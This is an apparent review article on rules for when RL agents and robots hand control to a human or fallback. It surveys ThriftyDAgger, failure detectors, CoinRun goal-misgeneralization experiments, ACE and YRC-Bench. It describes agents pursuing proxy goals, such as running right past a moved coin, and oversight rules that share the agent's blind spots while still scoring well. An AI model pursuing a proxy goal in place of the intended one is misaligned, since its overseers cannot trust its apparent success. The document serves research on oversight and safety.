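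The two single-signal versions are comparable because each robot succeeded alone in 49 of 100 attempts. With help available, the robot using the novelty signal succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, but the one using the risk signal succeeded in only 12 of 20, so the learned risk estimate evidently missed many of the failures. Adding risk to novelty raised success from 18 to 20 of 20, which is too small a difference to support much of a conclusion. The stronger argument for the risk signal is its effect on training.

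In a second experiment, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With *ThriftyDAgger*, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks and the participants found 33.0 pairs. The next best method that let the robots ask for help gave 5.1 tasks and 20.9 pairs. When participants had to watch the robots and decide when to step in, they had no time for the game, and the robots still completed only 5.1 tasks. *ThriftyDAgger* interrupted participants 7.9 times per session, against 22.1 for the most demanding method, and in this experiment fewer interruptions benefited both the people and the robots.

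In the last experiment, a real surgical robot had to thread a cable around four pegs using camera images. After training, it succeeded alone in 12 of 15 attempts, compared with 10 of 15 when a human had chosen the interventions during training and none when it had learned only by imitation. Both versions trained with interventions succeeded every time when they could get help.

### Later methods

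*ThriftyDAgger* is now a standard baseline for newer methods. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) argue that variance among proposals poorly predicts when a human would step in, so they train a function to predict this directly. The function is trained to output −1 for the human's own actions and +1 for agent actions that differ from the human's by more than a set amount. As the agent learns to act like the human, the predicted values drop and it requests help less often.

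After 2,000 steps of expert help for each method in a driving simulator, their agent completed 82% of routes alone, compared with 58% for *ThriftyDAgger* and 84% for the expert, which was a trained network, not a person. *ThriftyDAgger* also raises an older objection to signals based on disagreement: when a robot arm is moving through empty space, its movements can differ a good deal from the human's without causing harm.

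Other work predicts failure in robots controlled by large pretrained models. *SAFE* (2025) labels complete runs as successes or failures and trains a detector on the model's internal features. When the failure score crosses a threshold, the robot stops or a human takes over. The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses scores from past runs to limit the share of false alarms, as long as new runs resemble the old ones. *FailureSpot* (2026) calibrates on successful runs and lets the threshold vary during the task, since a score that is normal during a difficult grasp may be alarming later. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) avoids time-dependent thresholds because runs of a real task, such as opening a drawer, vary too much in length for the hundredth step of one run to match the hundredth step of another.

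*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026), the newest alternative, uses a separate pretrained model instead of the agent's internals. The model estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the camera images and the task instruction. The robot hands over if estimated progress falls steadily over the last 75 steps, with a drop of at least 0.05, or if it shows no upward trend over the last 225 steps.

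They compared the progress signal with *ThriftyDAgger* on four tasks with a real robot arm. After two rounds of corrections, the robot stacked blocks without help in 80% of attempts using the progress signal, against 55% using *ThriftyDAgger*. The success rates were 40% against 25% for putting a marker in a cup, 45% against 50% for moving a slice of bread, and 90% against 80% for emptying a basket. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so a difference of five percentage points is one attempt. The progress signal rarely triggered requests for help during runs that were going well, whereas *ThriftyDAgger* often did. However, the signal reacts only after progress stalls or reverses. The robot may fumble a grasp for several seconds first, and the request may come too late if the mistake is hard to undo.

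### Confident and wrong, unfamiliar and competent

The families of signals give different results because confidence, familiarity and competence are separate properties. On training levels, a good agent usually has all three, so any of the signals would seem to work there. When conditions change, the agent may have some of these properties without the others.

Cai and colleagues recorded both kinds of mismatch in their driving simulator, using the variance among proposed actions as the signal. In one run, the car in front suddenly turned right. The variance stayed below its threshold, so the agent didn't ask for help, and a safety violation followed. In another, the variance rose above the threshold on a curve the agent was handling correctly. A lower threshold would have caught more cases like the first but caused more false alarms like the second.

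In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, Zhao (2026) describes an agent that stayed competent in some conditions it had not met in training. The agent controls a simulated two-legged walker from images. When the walker's torso was three or five times heavier than in training, the agent's total reward per episode fell to about 26. It still earned 935 when Zhao changed the friction and 976 when Zhao doubled the damping of the joints. A rule that handed over control whenever the physics changed would have done so in all four conditions, although the agent hardly needed help in two of them.

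Zhao's own detector did not make that mistake. It compares the features of a short run of images with the average features of normal walking and of walking with a heavier torso, and picks the closer match. It classed about 99% of the states with altered friction or damping as normal. Whether a change in the environment registers as a novel input therefore depends on which features the detector uses, and a detector more sensitive to friction would have raised needless alarms.

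Zhao also measured how much unnecessary intervention can lower the reward. In an earlier version that could not class a state as normal, small networks trained for the heavier torsos adjusted the agent's action on every step. This lowered the reward by 23 under the changed friction and by 18 under the changed damping. When the option to class a state as normal was added, the losses were 8 and 3. A capable human would presumably do less harm than a correction meant for a different problem, but the agent would still incur the query penalty on every step.

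With the heavier torsos, the alarm was justified. A related detector separated those states from normal ones almost perfectly, including for torso weights not used to set it up. But even the networks Zhao had trained for this problem raised the reward by only 5 to 8, from about 26. The work is a preprint about simulated bodies, and its corrections are not hand-overs to a fallback. Still, it shows that a detector can correctly flag a situation the agent handles badly when the available help improves the result very little.

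## What happens when the agent relies on the wrong feature

Trinh and colleagues tested whether an agent that has learned to go right would ask for help, based on the signals described above, before it runs past a coin that has been moved.

### The moved-coin experiment

Both the agent and its fallback learned through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that improves a policy in small steps, making actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. The agent had trained with coins only at the far right, while the fallback had trained with coins in random places. In each experiment, the agent played 1,000 different levels where the coin had been moved, and it could get help one step at a time.

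Trinh and colleagues plotted average reward against help rate rather than setting a query cost, because the cost of a supervisor's time relative to that of a mistake varies so much between applications. Each threshold gives a rule one point on the plot, and one rule is better than another if it earns more reward at the same help rate. Readers who know their query cost can subtract it afterwards.

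The agent earned more with each of the five confidence-based rules than it did alone, even at very low help rates, and the rules did not differ significantly from one another. This result supports confidence scores less than it appears to, because the fallback had trained on moved coins and would probably have helped whenever it took over.

In the recorded episodes, most requests came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had already missed the coin. The agent rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was the real difference from training. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may detect at the wall that the coin is missing and the level isn't ending. A simpler explanation is that the agent had no practice at standing against a bare wall, because in training the coin stood next to the wall and touching the coin ended the level. Its action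 probabilities may be spread out there because training never favoured one action over another.

The next rules applied the novelty detector Deep SVDD to either the raw image or the agent's internal features. Trinh and colleagues expected a coin in the middle of a level to raise the novelty score immediately. The detector clearly beat the confidence scores when it used the agent's features, but only barely when it used raw images.

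They then tried asking at random, with the same probability on every step. This clearly beat the confidence scores and did about as well as the novelty detectors. The match must be mainly with the detector that used the agent's features, since the one that used raw images was hardly better than the confidence scores. The feature-based detector made requests throughout the level, and they found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of the coin. Its advantage over the confidence scores may therefore come from spreading its requests out, as the random rule does.

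Suppose an episode lasts 400 steps and the agent reaches the wall after 100. At a help rate of 10%, the fallback acts on 40 steps. About 10 of these come before the wall if the agent asks for help at random, but only 4 do if it makes 90% of its requests at the wall. Help is also more useful before the wall, because one well-timed jump by the fallback can carry the character onto the ledge where the coin is. Going back for a missed coin takes many steps in a row, and the agent heads right again whenever it regains control.

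Random requests are still poorly targeted. If the coin is in view ahead of the agent for 20 steps and the agent asks for help on each step with probability 0.1, the chance of at least one request in that time is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The chance of at least three is only about 32%. With a rule that could detect the coin, the agent would make all its requests in those 20 steps.

### Rules trained on the moved coins

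Trinh and colleagues built two oracle rules to find out how much better a rule could do. They trained both with PPO on moved-coin levels, giving one the raw image and the other the agent's internal features. Designers usually couldn't build either rule in practice, because they rarely have the test conditions to train on.

Both rules earned far more than random requests, and more than the fallback earned playing alone on the type of level it had trained on. Under the image-based rule, the agent asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and 0% when it was absent. (Every level has a coin, so "present" presumably means visible.) Under the feature-based rule, it asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. These requests tended to come near ledges, where the agent has to choose between walking on and jumping, and seemed unrelated to the coin.

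| Rule | What it uses | When it asked | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | Action probabilities or logits | Mostly at the right-hand wall | Above the agent alone |
| Novelty of the image | Raw image | No pattern given | Barely above the confidence scores |
| Novelty of the features | Agent's internal features | Throughout the level, unrelated to the coin | Clearly above the confidence scores |
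| Random | Nothing | Evenly | About the same as novelty of the features |
| Image-based oracle | Raw image | 11.4% of steps with the coin, 0% without | Above the fallback alone |
| Feature-based oracle | Agent's internal features | 6.1% of steps with the coin, 13.4% without, often near ledges | Above the fallback alone |

There seems to have been no penalty keeping these help rates low. Trinh and colleagues left the cost of help out of the agent's reward, and they mention no penalty in training the oracle rules. Without one, avoiding help doesn't improve a rule's reward where the agent and the fallback would do equally well. The image-based rule never called the fallback without a coin in view, which suggests that the agent played slightly better there, perhaps because it moved faster or died less often. This would also explain how a mixture of the two could beat the fallback alone. However,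 the rule may just have settled on one of two equally good choices, and the paper doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

A penalty for using help would not have changed how the two rules ranked against full deference. Under the formula of Danesh and colleagues, with α = 1 and episodes as long as the fallback's, the penalty would be at most 11.4% of the fallback's average reward for the image-based rule and 13.4% for the feature-based one. Full deference would lose 100%. Both rules earn more reward than the fallback even without a penalty, so they beat full deference at every value of α.

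### Useful skills and the wrong goal

The agent is worth leaving in control because its movement skills still work after the coin moves. But the same training also gave it a habit of moving to the right. A hand-off rule that detects the coin independently of the agent can correct this habit while still making use of the agent's skills. The image-based oracle did this with help on about one step in nine while the coin was in view.

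The feature-based oracle instead got its high reward by calling the fallback near ledges, without detecting coins. This worked because many of its training levels had the coin on a ledge. The hand-off rule used ledges as a proxy for coins, just as the agent used the rightward direction. Oversight that relies on the agent's features can therefore make the same kind of mistake as the agent, and a good score won't reveal it.

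Suppose 70 of 100 levels have their coin on a ledge and 30 have it elsewhere. An agent that asks the fallback for help at every ledge gets all 70 ledge coins. If it also hits half of the other 30 by accident, it succeeds on 85 levels. In 100 new levels with the same ledges, only 20 coins are on ledges. The agent gets those 20 with the fallback's help and 40 of the other 80 by accident, so its success rate falls to 60%. Its help rate may hardly change, because it still passes as many ledges as before.

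Trinh and colleagues compared help rates with and without the goal object in view, which is a better check than looking at reward and total help, but still a rough one. If coins are often on ledges and the feature-based rule makes the agent ask for help near ledges, the agent should ask more often when a coin is in view, but it asked less often. Perhaps it asked before the jump, when the ledge was visible and the coin above it was not. The ledge explanation comes from watching episodes, and the two percentages don't confirm it.

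### Does the agent represent the coin?

Trinh and colleagues conclude from the rules' behaviour that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. The best evidence is the contrast between the two oracles, which had the same fallback and learned from the same reward. The rule with access to the image found the coin, but the rule with access only to the agent's features did not. However, the ledge strategy earned so much reward that training may have settled on it even if the features contained some information about the coin. In much the same way, the agent itself learned to run right although the coin was on its screen.

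A more direct test is to train a probe to predict from the agent's feature vector v whether the coin is visible. Each of many images is labeled y = 1 if the coin is visible and y = 0 if not, and training fits weights w and a constant b so that the probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · v + b))) predicts y. If the probe does no better than chance on new images, a simple rule can't tell from those features whether the coin is visible. If it does well, the features contained that information and the hand-off rule failed to use it. Trinh and colleagues report no such probe.

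In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent with PPO for about 2 billion steps, with the coin at the end of every level. They grouped the activity in the third of the network's five image-processing layers into a small number of features, one of which responded to coins. In one episode, the agent's estimate of its chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape next to a wall as a coin.

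An agent trained with the coin always at the end can therefore develop a coin feature. The same agent runs past the coin when it has been moved, so having this feature does not make an agent pursue the coin. Trinh and colleagues may still be right about their own agent. They used the second-to-last layer, where a network may have dropped or mixed information that was clear in the middle. Hilton and colleagues found interpretable features much harder to find in the other layers. The two agents also played slightly different versions of the game.

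Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's "critic", which PPO trains alongside the policy to estimate how much reward is still to come. They averaged the critic's estimates over 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin visible. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage, so the critic's output didn't depend on it, although an earlier part of the network could still have represented the coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. A rule that hands over when expected success is low would therefore not have triggered as the agent ran past the coin, because the estimate was rising towards the wall.

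The clearest case of an agent ignoring a goal it represents is a maze-solving agent that Langosco's team trained to find cheese in the five-by-five region at the top right of the maze. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied this agent in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between them, three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps to reach it, so the agent seemed to be drawn to cheese that was visibly close.

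A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels and identified 11 that track the position of the cheese. They then replaced the numbers in those 11 channels with numbers recorded in another maze. The agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 numbers was often enough to send the agent to a spot the experimenters chose, although the agent sometimes ignored that spot, as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

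The maze agent gained something by locating the cheese, because the cheese moved around within the corner region during training, whereas the CoinRun agent could find its coin by running to the wall. The maze result shows that an agent can represent a goal it doesn't pursue, but it doesn't show that the CoinRun agent represented the coin.

If the middle of the network tracks the coin, a hand-off rule could use those layers without changing the agent. But someone would first have to know that the coin matters and find the channels that track it, and there may be several. When Hilton and colleagues edited their network to remove the feature for buzzsaws, the agent failed because of buzzsaws on 12.8% of levels, up from 0.4%. When the buzzsaws were made invisible instead, the unedited agent failed because of them on 32.2% of levels, so the edited network was evidently still detecting many buzzsaws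 by other means.

### Varying the coin's position in training

If the features are the problem, developers can try to change them during training. Hilton and colleagues propose that a network develops interpretable features for the things that vary in its training environment. They had two researchers rate agents' features, and on average the researchers judged 20% interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels and about 84% in agents trained on 100,000. The ratings were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues call their idea "highly unproven". Still, it suggests that varying the coin's position during training could help an agent learn to track the coin.

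In the experiment by Langosco and colleagues described earlier, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels helped greatly, and higher percentages helped more. At 2%, an agent that ignored the coin would have lost an average of at most 0.2 of the 10 points available per training level, so a very small loss of reward was enough to change what the agent learned.

Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position slightly in every level. In one version, the coin appeared at one of three horizontal positions, spaced 10% apart, in the last 20% of the level. Agents trained this way learned to collect coins anywhere in a level, including the first half, where they had never seen one. The effect does not seem specific to PPO, because this group used a different training algorithm.

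Unlike asking for help, this remedy requires no fallback and leaves the agent in full control. But somebody has to know in advance what to vary. In CoinRun the answer is obvious after the failure. Shah and colleagues describe another game, in which an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and can pick up shields for protection. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always around, and tested it on 200-step episodes. Once it had destroyed the monsters, it kept collecting shields it no longer needed when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem. The first agent's training had lacked variety in episode length, which few designers would have thought to check.

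A related difficulty is that useful levels may be too rare to affect training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues address this by choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the reward an ideal agent would earn on a level and the reward the current agent earns. A level where the agent runs past the goal has high regret, so it comes up more often. This method was more robust than a fixed random mix of levels in their small grid worlds, but it still needs a level generator that can produce the useful levels.

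Even when a proxy and the intended feature predict the reward equally well in training, the form of the input can make the proxy easier for a network to learn. In one maze from the same work, a mouse has to find cheese that normally lies on a dish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues copied the dish's position into several channels of the agent's input to encourage the agent to learn a policy based on the dish.

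The point in training at which an agent sees the varied levels may also matter. Brown and Young trained agents in two stages, with a different goal object in each, and found that the agents still valued features of the first goal after the second stage, even if the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued the second goal's new feature less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the stages could significantly change an agent's final preferences. The experiments used small mazes, and the goals were objects instead of positions. But if the pattern holds more widely, retraining a CoinRun agent on levels with moved coins after it has learned to go right may work less well than including those levels from the start.

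### Learning two goals and asking which is right

Concept extrapolation is an attempt to correct the goal after training, without any reward from the new environment. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied a method called ACE to the moved-coin problem. The method belongs to Aligned AI, the company where two of them worked. They describe ACE's inputs and outputs but not its algorithm.

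The agent first trains on levels with the coin at the right, where it learns which situations bring a reward. It then explores 50 levels where the coin has been moved, mostly by moving right, and saves the images from the first 50 steps of each. It gets no reward in these levels. ACE compares the images with the training data and produces two hypotheses about what the reward was for, both of which fit everything that happened in training. One matches "reach the right-hand end" and the other matches "get the coin".

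One version of the agent, which Armstrong and colleagues call "prudent", pursues the average of the two hypotheses. In the other version, a human looks at two images, each showing a situation that one hypothesis rates highly, and picks the right one. The agent then trains for another 100,000 steps on moved-coin levels, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward. Armstrong and colleagues then scored all versions on 50,000 new levels.

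| Agent | Levels on which it got the coin | Margin over moving right at random |
|---|---|---|
| Random mix of rightward moves and jumps | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| ACE, average of both hypotheses | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE, human picks the hypothesis | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

Armstrong and colleagues call the last result "a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent", comparing the margins of 16.20 and 3.63. The share of levels on which the agent got the coin rose by about a fifth, from 59.13% to 71.70%, and the share on which it missed fell by about 31%. The best agent still failed on more than a quarter of the levels, although the paper's subtitle is *Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*. The scores don't show how many of those failures were deaths rather than coins left behind.

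The change in behaviour is clearer in individual episodes. In one, the standard agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it, while the ACE agent turns back and collects the coin. The percentages are not directly comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues, because the two groups calculated their baselines differently. The paper gives a single figure for each agent, so it is also unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

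The human helped here too, by supplying one bit of information about the goal, which the agent used in every later episode. In the experiment of Trinh and colleagues, the fallback supplied one action at a time, and the agent learned nothing from it. Asking about the goal requires far less help than asking about each jump, if the question can be put clearly. But ACE also had images from the new environment and practised there before the test, whereas the confidence scores and novelty detectors had neither advantage.

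The two approaches could be combined. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping every hypothesis that fits the training data and deferring to a human where they disagree. In CoinRun, the agent would run right along an empty stretch of floor under either goal, so it would stay in control. Near a coin on a ledge, it would jump up under one goal and run on under the other, so it would hand over before passing the coin. This rule would not depend on the agent's confidence or on the novelty of the image. Armstrong and colleagues used their two hypotheses to choose a goal and did not test them as a trigger for requests.

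Shah and colleagues warn that requiring all the hypotheses to agree may make an agent too cautious. With enough hypotheses, some pair will disagree on almost every step, and the agent will keep asking. Weighting the hypotheses by plausibility reduces the number of requests, but the agent's behavior then depends heavily on the weights. The method also fails if "get the coin" is missing from the list, since the remaining hypotheses could all agree on running right.

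## Choosing a hand-off rule before the agent has met the expert

The oracle rules in the moved-coin experiment were trained on moved coins with the real fallback. A designer who must choose a rule before deployment usually has neither the changed tasks nor the fallback. Danesh and colleagues call this problem Learning to Yield and Request Control, or YRC. The designer has the agent and its training tasks, which the agent has mastered. The rule must then divide control on changed tasks between the agent and a fallback that is good at those tasks but was absent when the designer chose the rule.

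Because the agent succeeds alone on its training tasks, its training contains no examples of useful help. In deployment, the tasks are different, and the fallback's actions can take the agent to places it would never have reached alone. In CoinRun, the fallback might climb to a high ledge and return control there to an agent that has always taken the lower route. In the journal version, Danesh and colleagues call this setting YRC-0 and describe it as unsupervised, meaning that the agent never interacts with the fallback during training.

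Related research usually assumes more information than YRC-0 allows. In "learning to defer", a model learns which of its predictions to leave to experts. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo and Mohri, 2025) points out that standard training queries every expert on every training example, and proposes algorithms that query only some of the experts each time. The method in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) doesn't train a deferral rule and needs up to 91.3% fewer expert labels, but it still uses small datasets to assess the experts. The paper leaves doing without those datasets to future work, whereas YRC-0 rules them out from the start and also changes the tasks.

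### Proposing and validating rules

Danesh and colleagues split the choice of a rule into two jobs. A proposer produces candidate rules, and a validator predicts how well each would perform in use. The designer deploys the candidate with the best predicted performance. For an agent that asks at random, the candidates are different probabilities of asking on each step. For a rule based on a confidence score, the candidates are 11 percentile thresholds. For a rule that is a neural network, each adjustment to the weights during training produces another candidate.

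Hand-off rules are difficult to validate because scoring them on the training tasks is uninformative. The agent does well alone on those tasks, so if asking for help is penalized, the best-scoring rule is likely to be never to ask. *DuoAI* (Nguyen, 2025), a Python package that draws on the benchmark, keeps the same problem. According to its *Problem setting*, the agent must predict how well it will work with a partner, although it trained alone and in different environments.

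A perfect validator would try each rule μ under the real conditions:

V\*(μ) = Eval(μ; πᵃ, πᶠ, test tasks).

Eval runs the rule with the given agent, fallback and tasks, and returns the area under the line of net reward against α. Of the three ingredients, the designer has only the agent, πᵃ. The simulated validator replaces all three:

Ṽ(μ) = Eval(μ; πʷ, πᵃ, training tasks),

where πʷ is a weakened copy of the agent.

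### A rehearsal with stand-ins

Only the training tasks are available, so they have to stand in for the test tasks. The finished agent is already good at the training tasks, so it can stand in for the fallback. The stand-in for the agent must be bad at them, so Danesh and colleagues train a weaker version with the same algorithm. In CoinRun, this weaker version attempts easy levels and can hand over to the finished agent. The validator scores every candidate rule on such runs. The best-scoring rule is then used on hard levels, where the finished agent plays and can hand over to the real fallback.

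The paper describes the weakening in two ways. According to the main text, the copy trains on a limited number of tasks. According to the appendix, the copies for the two suites of games see the same range of tasks as the agent but get half as much training, while the copies for the robot tasks learn from 10 demonstrations instead of 100. The difference could matter because a copy trained on few levels fails on unfamiliar ones, much as the real agent will, while a copy that stopped training early may be uncertain on familiar levels too.

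Ideally, the copy would earn as much reward on the training tasks as the real agent will earn on the test tasks. Matching the two exactly in so many environments would have taken too much computation, so Danesh and colleagues used two looser conditions. The copy's average reward on the training tasks must be at most five times the agent's average on the test tasks, and at most half the agent's average on the training tasks.

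Suppose the agent averages 10 in training and 1 in the test. The ideal copy would average 1, but a copy that averages 5 also meets both conditions. A copy that strong makes help look less valuable than it will be, so the validator may pick a rule that has the agent ask for help too rarely. The conditions set no lower limit on the copy's performance, so it could also be much weaker than the real agent, which would favour rules that have the agent ask too often.

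Checking the first condition requires knowing how well the agent will do on the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues call this a minimal assumption, since nobody could predict a rule's performance without some idea of how far the test conditions differ from training. That is fair, but the information may be hard to get, because someone has to let the agent attempt the test tasks or estimate its performance another way. If the agent attempts them, the designer could also record its confidence scores, and would then know more than the YRC problem allows.

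The researchers left out environments for which they couldn't build a copy that met the conditions, and they report in a footnote that simulated validation performed poorly in many of them. The published results therefore show how well the method works when a suitable copy can be built. A designer who can't build one has reason not to trust the simulation.

A confidence threshold may also give the real agent a different help rate from the weakened copy, whose runs supply the candidate thresholds. Half-trained agents often spread their probabilities more widely than finished ones, so a threshold of 0.5 might make the copy ask on 40% of steps in rehearsal but the real agent on only 10% in use. Random asking avoids this problem, because an agent that asks with probability 0.2 has a help rate of about 20% in both settings.

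A rehearsal on training tasks would also do little against goal misgeneralization. If every CoinRun training level has its coin at the right-hand end, the weakened copy fails because it jumps badly, and the agent, acting as the fallback, rescues it by jumping well and running right. A rule can score well by handing over at difficult jumps. The rehearsal contains no coin that the agent would run past, so a rule gains nothing by detecting one. YRC-Bench doesn't expose this weakness because its CoinRun test makes the levels harder but doesn't move the coin.

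### Results in 19 environments

The first version of the benchmark covers three suites of tasks. Each has a different kind of gap between training and test.

| Suite | Environments | What changes in the test | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid: puzzles on a grid | 3 | Larger or more complex layouts | A network trained on the test tasks |
| Procgen: video games, including CoinRun | 11 | Hard levels in place of easy ones | A network trained on the test tasks |
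| CLIPort: a robot arm that follows written instructions | 5 | New object shapes and colours | A hand-written program |

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods and evaluated more than 2,600 rules. Three methods are fixed: always use the fallback, always use the agent, or toss a fair coin at each step. Another asks at random with a probability that the validator chooses. Five use the confidence scores described earlier. Seven use the novelty detector Deep SVDD, one for each combination of its three possible inputs. The last seven are oracle rules with the same combinations of inputs. A designer could use the other 16 methods in practice.

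None of the practical methods had the highest average area in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Random asking was among the strongest and beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. But counting first places is a coarse way to compare methods. With 16 methods and 19 environments, the average is about 1.2 first places per method, so a method with three is not far ahead. The count also ignores margins, so a method that came a close second everywhere would get no credit. The count is much stronger evidence that no method dominates than it is for any ranking of the methods.

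The same caution applies to the evidence for simulated validation. Methods that used it took first place in 14 of the 19 environments, which Danesh and colleagues present as a sign that it works. But 13 of the 16 practical methods used it, so they would have taken about 15 first places if the winners had been picked at random.

Random asking may do well partly because its help rate carries over from the rehearsal to the test, while a threshold's may not. It can also do clearly worse than asking based on confidence scores when conditions suit those scores better. Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, let a small language model pass difficult steps to a larger one. On 52 held-out tasks that involved calling software tools, the small model alone succeeded 67.3% of the time. Passing on random steps raised this to 75.4%, with a help rate of 33.8%, and passing on steps where the model was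 uncertain raised it to 82.7%, with a help rate of 30.8%. The gap between the two rules is about four tasks, so it may not hold up in a larger test. Held-out tasks from one collection are also an easier test than changed tasks with an unfamiliar fallback.

Confidence scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, mostly in Procgen and CLIPort. With moved coins, the novelty detector that used the agent's features had done better than the confidence scores. The type of change may explain the reversal. An agent may well hesitate before a harder jump, which lowers its confidence, but it does not hesitate when it runs past a moved coin. Danesh and colleagues suggest that confidence scores are often enough when the change affects the agent's behaviour more than the look of the environment. CLIPort does not fit this explanation well, because its test tasks differ in the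 shapes and colours of the objects. The comparison is also weak evidence about novelty detection in general, since it included only one detector, run with its software library's default settings.

### Finding the weak component

Because the proposer and validator are separate, Danesh and colleagues could test which one limits a method's performance. For each environment, they took the best practical method that used simulated validation and replaced one component at a time with an ideal version.

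The first test replaced the simulated validator with an ideal one, which tries every candidate with the real agent, the real fallback and the real test tasks. This brought little improvement except in CoinRun and Bossfight, a combat game, so the simulation had usually picked a candidate about as good as any on the list. This result is better evidence for simulated validation than the count of first places, although it comes only from environments where the simulation met the two conditions.

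Danesh and colleagues then replaced the proposer with an ideal one, which trains neural networks with PPO on the test tasks with the real fallback present. The simulated validator still made the final choice. Performance rose substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. They conclude that the practical methods search too narrow a range of rules. If all 11 thresholds give mediocre results, even a perfect validator has no good one to choose.

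A threshold on maximum probability, margin or entropy ignores which actions the probabilities belong to. Suppose an agent can run, jump or stand still. In one state it gives running and jumping a probability of 0.5 each, and in another it gives running and standing still 0.5 each. All three scores are identical in the two states, so a threshold on any of them has to treat the states alike. Yet an even split between running and jumping may be harmless on open floor, while one between running and standing still may mean that the agent is stuck. A neural network that receives all three action probabilities could trigger a request for help in the second state only.

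The ideal proposer searches more complex rules, but it also learns from the test tasks and the real fallback, which aren't available to the other proposers. The experiment doesn't fully separate these two effects, and some of the improvement must come from the extra information. A fairer comparison would train the same networks in the rehearsal, against the weakened copy. The benchmark's software allows this, and Danesh and colleagues call it a promising direction for future work. Complex rules might do well there, or they might fit quirks of the weakened copy that the real agent doesn't share, which is much less likely with a threshold.

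Using a trained network to estimate the best achievable performance avoids relying on a person to mark the steps where the agent needs help. According to DuoAI's *Skyline*, people may be poor judges of this, because agents don't perceive the world as humans do, and a situation that is easy for one may be difficult for the other. But PPO isn't guaranteed to find the best possible rule, so the oracle's score may underestimate the best achievable performance.

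### The raw observation and the agent's internals

Of the seven oracle versions, those that received the raw observation did better in 15 of the 19 environments than those that had only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't acquire useful, easily extracted information about its own uncertainty. The two oracles in the moved-coin experiment differed in the same way.

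The advantage was clearer in Procgen and CLIPort than in MiniGrid. A MiniGrid observation is a compact symbolic description of the grid, and the agent's features contain most of what matters in it. An image from a video game or a camera contains much more, and the agent may have discarded some of it during training. Danesh and colleagues therefore recommend rules that use the raw observation, unless the observation is hard to model and the agent's features are rich.

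That advice comes from rules trained under test conditions. Such a rule can learn which parts of the image predict that the agent will need help. In the YRC setting, the designer has no examples to learn this from. The novelty detector, which could also use the raw image, generally did worse than the confidence scores. The advice applies more directly to agents that stay in use for a long time, because their hand-off rule can keep learning with the real fallback.

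### Where simple rules come close

In three environments, practical rules came close to the oracle. One was DoorKey, a MiniGrid puzzle in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. The agent trained on 5-by-5 grids and was tested on 8-by-8 grids. A rule based on a threshold for the maximum logit performed as well as the oracle. Danesh and colleagues attribute this to the rule interrupting the agent before a mistaken step disrupted the sequence.

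In LavaGap, another MiniGrid task, stepping into the lava ends the attempt. The rules that came closest to the oracle used the probability margin or a novelty detector that received the agent's features and action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues suggest that the lava creates a clean boundary between where the agent moves confidently and the edge, where it is uncertain. The other success was in Climber, a Procgen game about climbing upwards, where rules based on confidence scores were statistically indistinguishable from the oracle. There the agent supposedly handled difficult but familiar obstacles itself and handed over when it met new kinds of gap.

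These explanations are plausible, but high scores alone don't establish them. In the moved-coin experiment, the oracle rule that asked near ledges also scored well. Confirming that the LavaGap rule works for the suggested reason would require comparing its requests at the edge of the lava with those elsewhere.

In CLIPort, by contrast, every practical rule scored well below even the worst oracle. The gap was smallest in packing pairs of objects into boxes, where the worst oracle scored 0.83, 13.7% higher than the best practical rule's 0.73. The worst oracle's lead was at least 20.9% in separating piles, 30.7% in assembling kits, 35.1% in putting a block in a bowl and 40.3% in stacking a pyramid of blocks.

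The packing task most directly supports the view that thresholds are too simple. The worst oracle there received only the agent's action probabilities, and the best practical rules were thresholds on confidence scores, which come from the same output. That output therefore held useful information that the thresholds missed. However, the oracle had the advantage of training on the test tasks. If that training found a near-optimal rule, the gap of 0.10 is the most a more complex rule could have gained from the same probabilities without it.

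### Programs, prices and episodes

All the experts in YRC-Bench are programs, which can take over in the middle of a jump and play equally well on the first request and the hundredth. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that simulated experts may not capture the variability and biases of people. This matters especially for the finding that asking at random works well, because random asking hands over control for single, scattered steps. A program can handle these far better than a person, who first has to work out what is going on.

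The benchmark applies a fixed penalty for each step of help, but DuoAI lets users add a separate penalty each time control switches between the agent and the expert. Adding this penalty could change the ranking of methods, because two rules with the same help rate may differ greatly in how often they transfer control.

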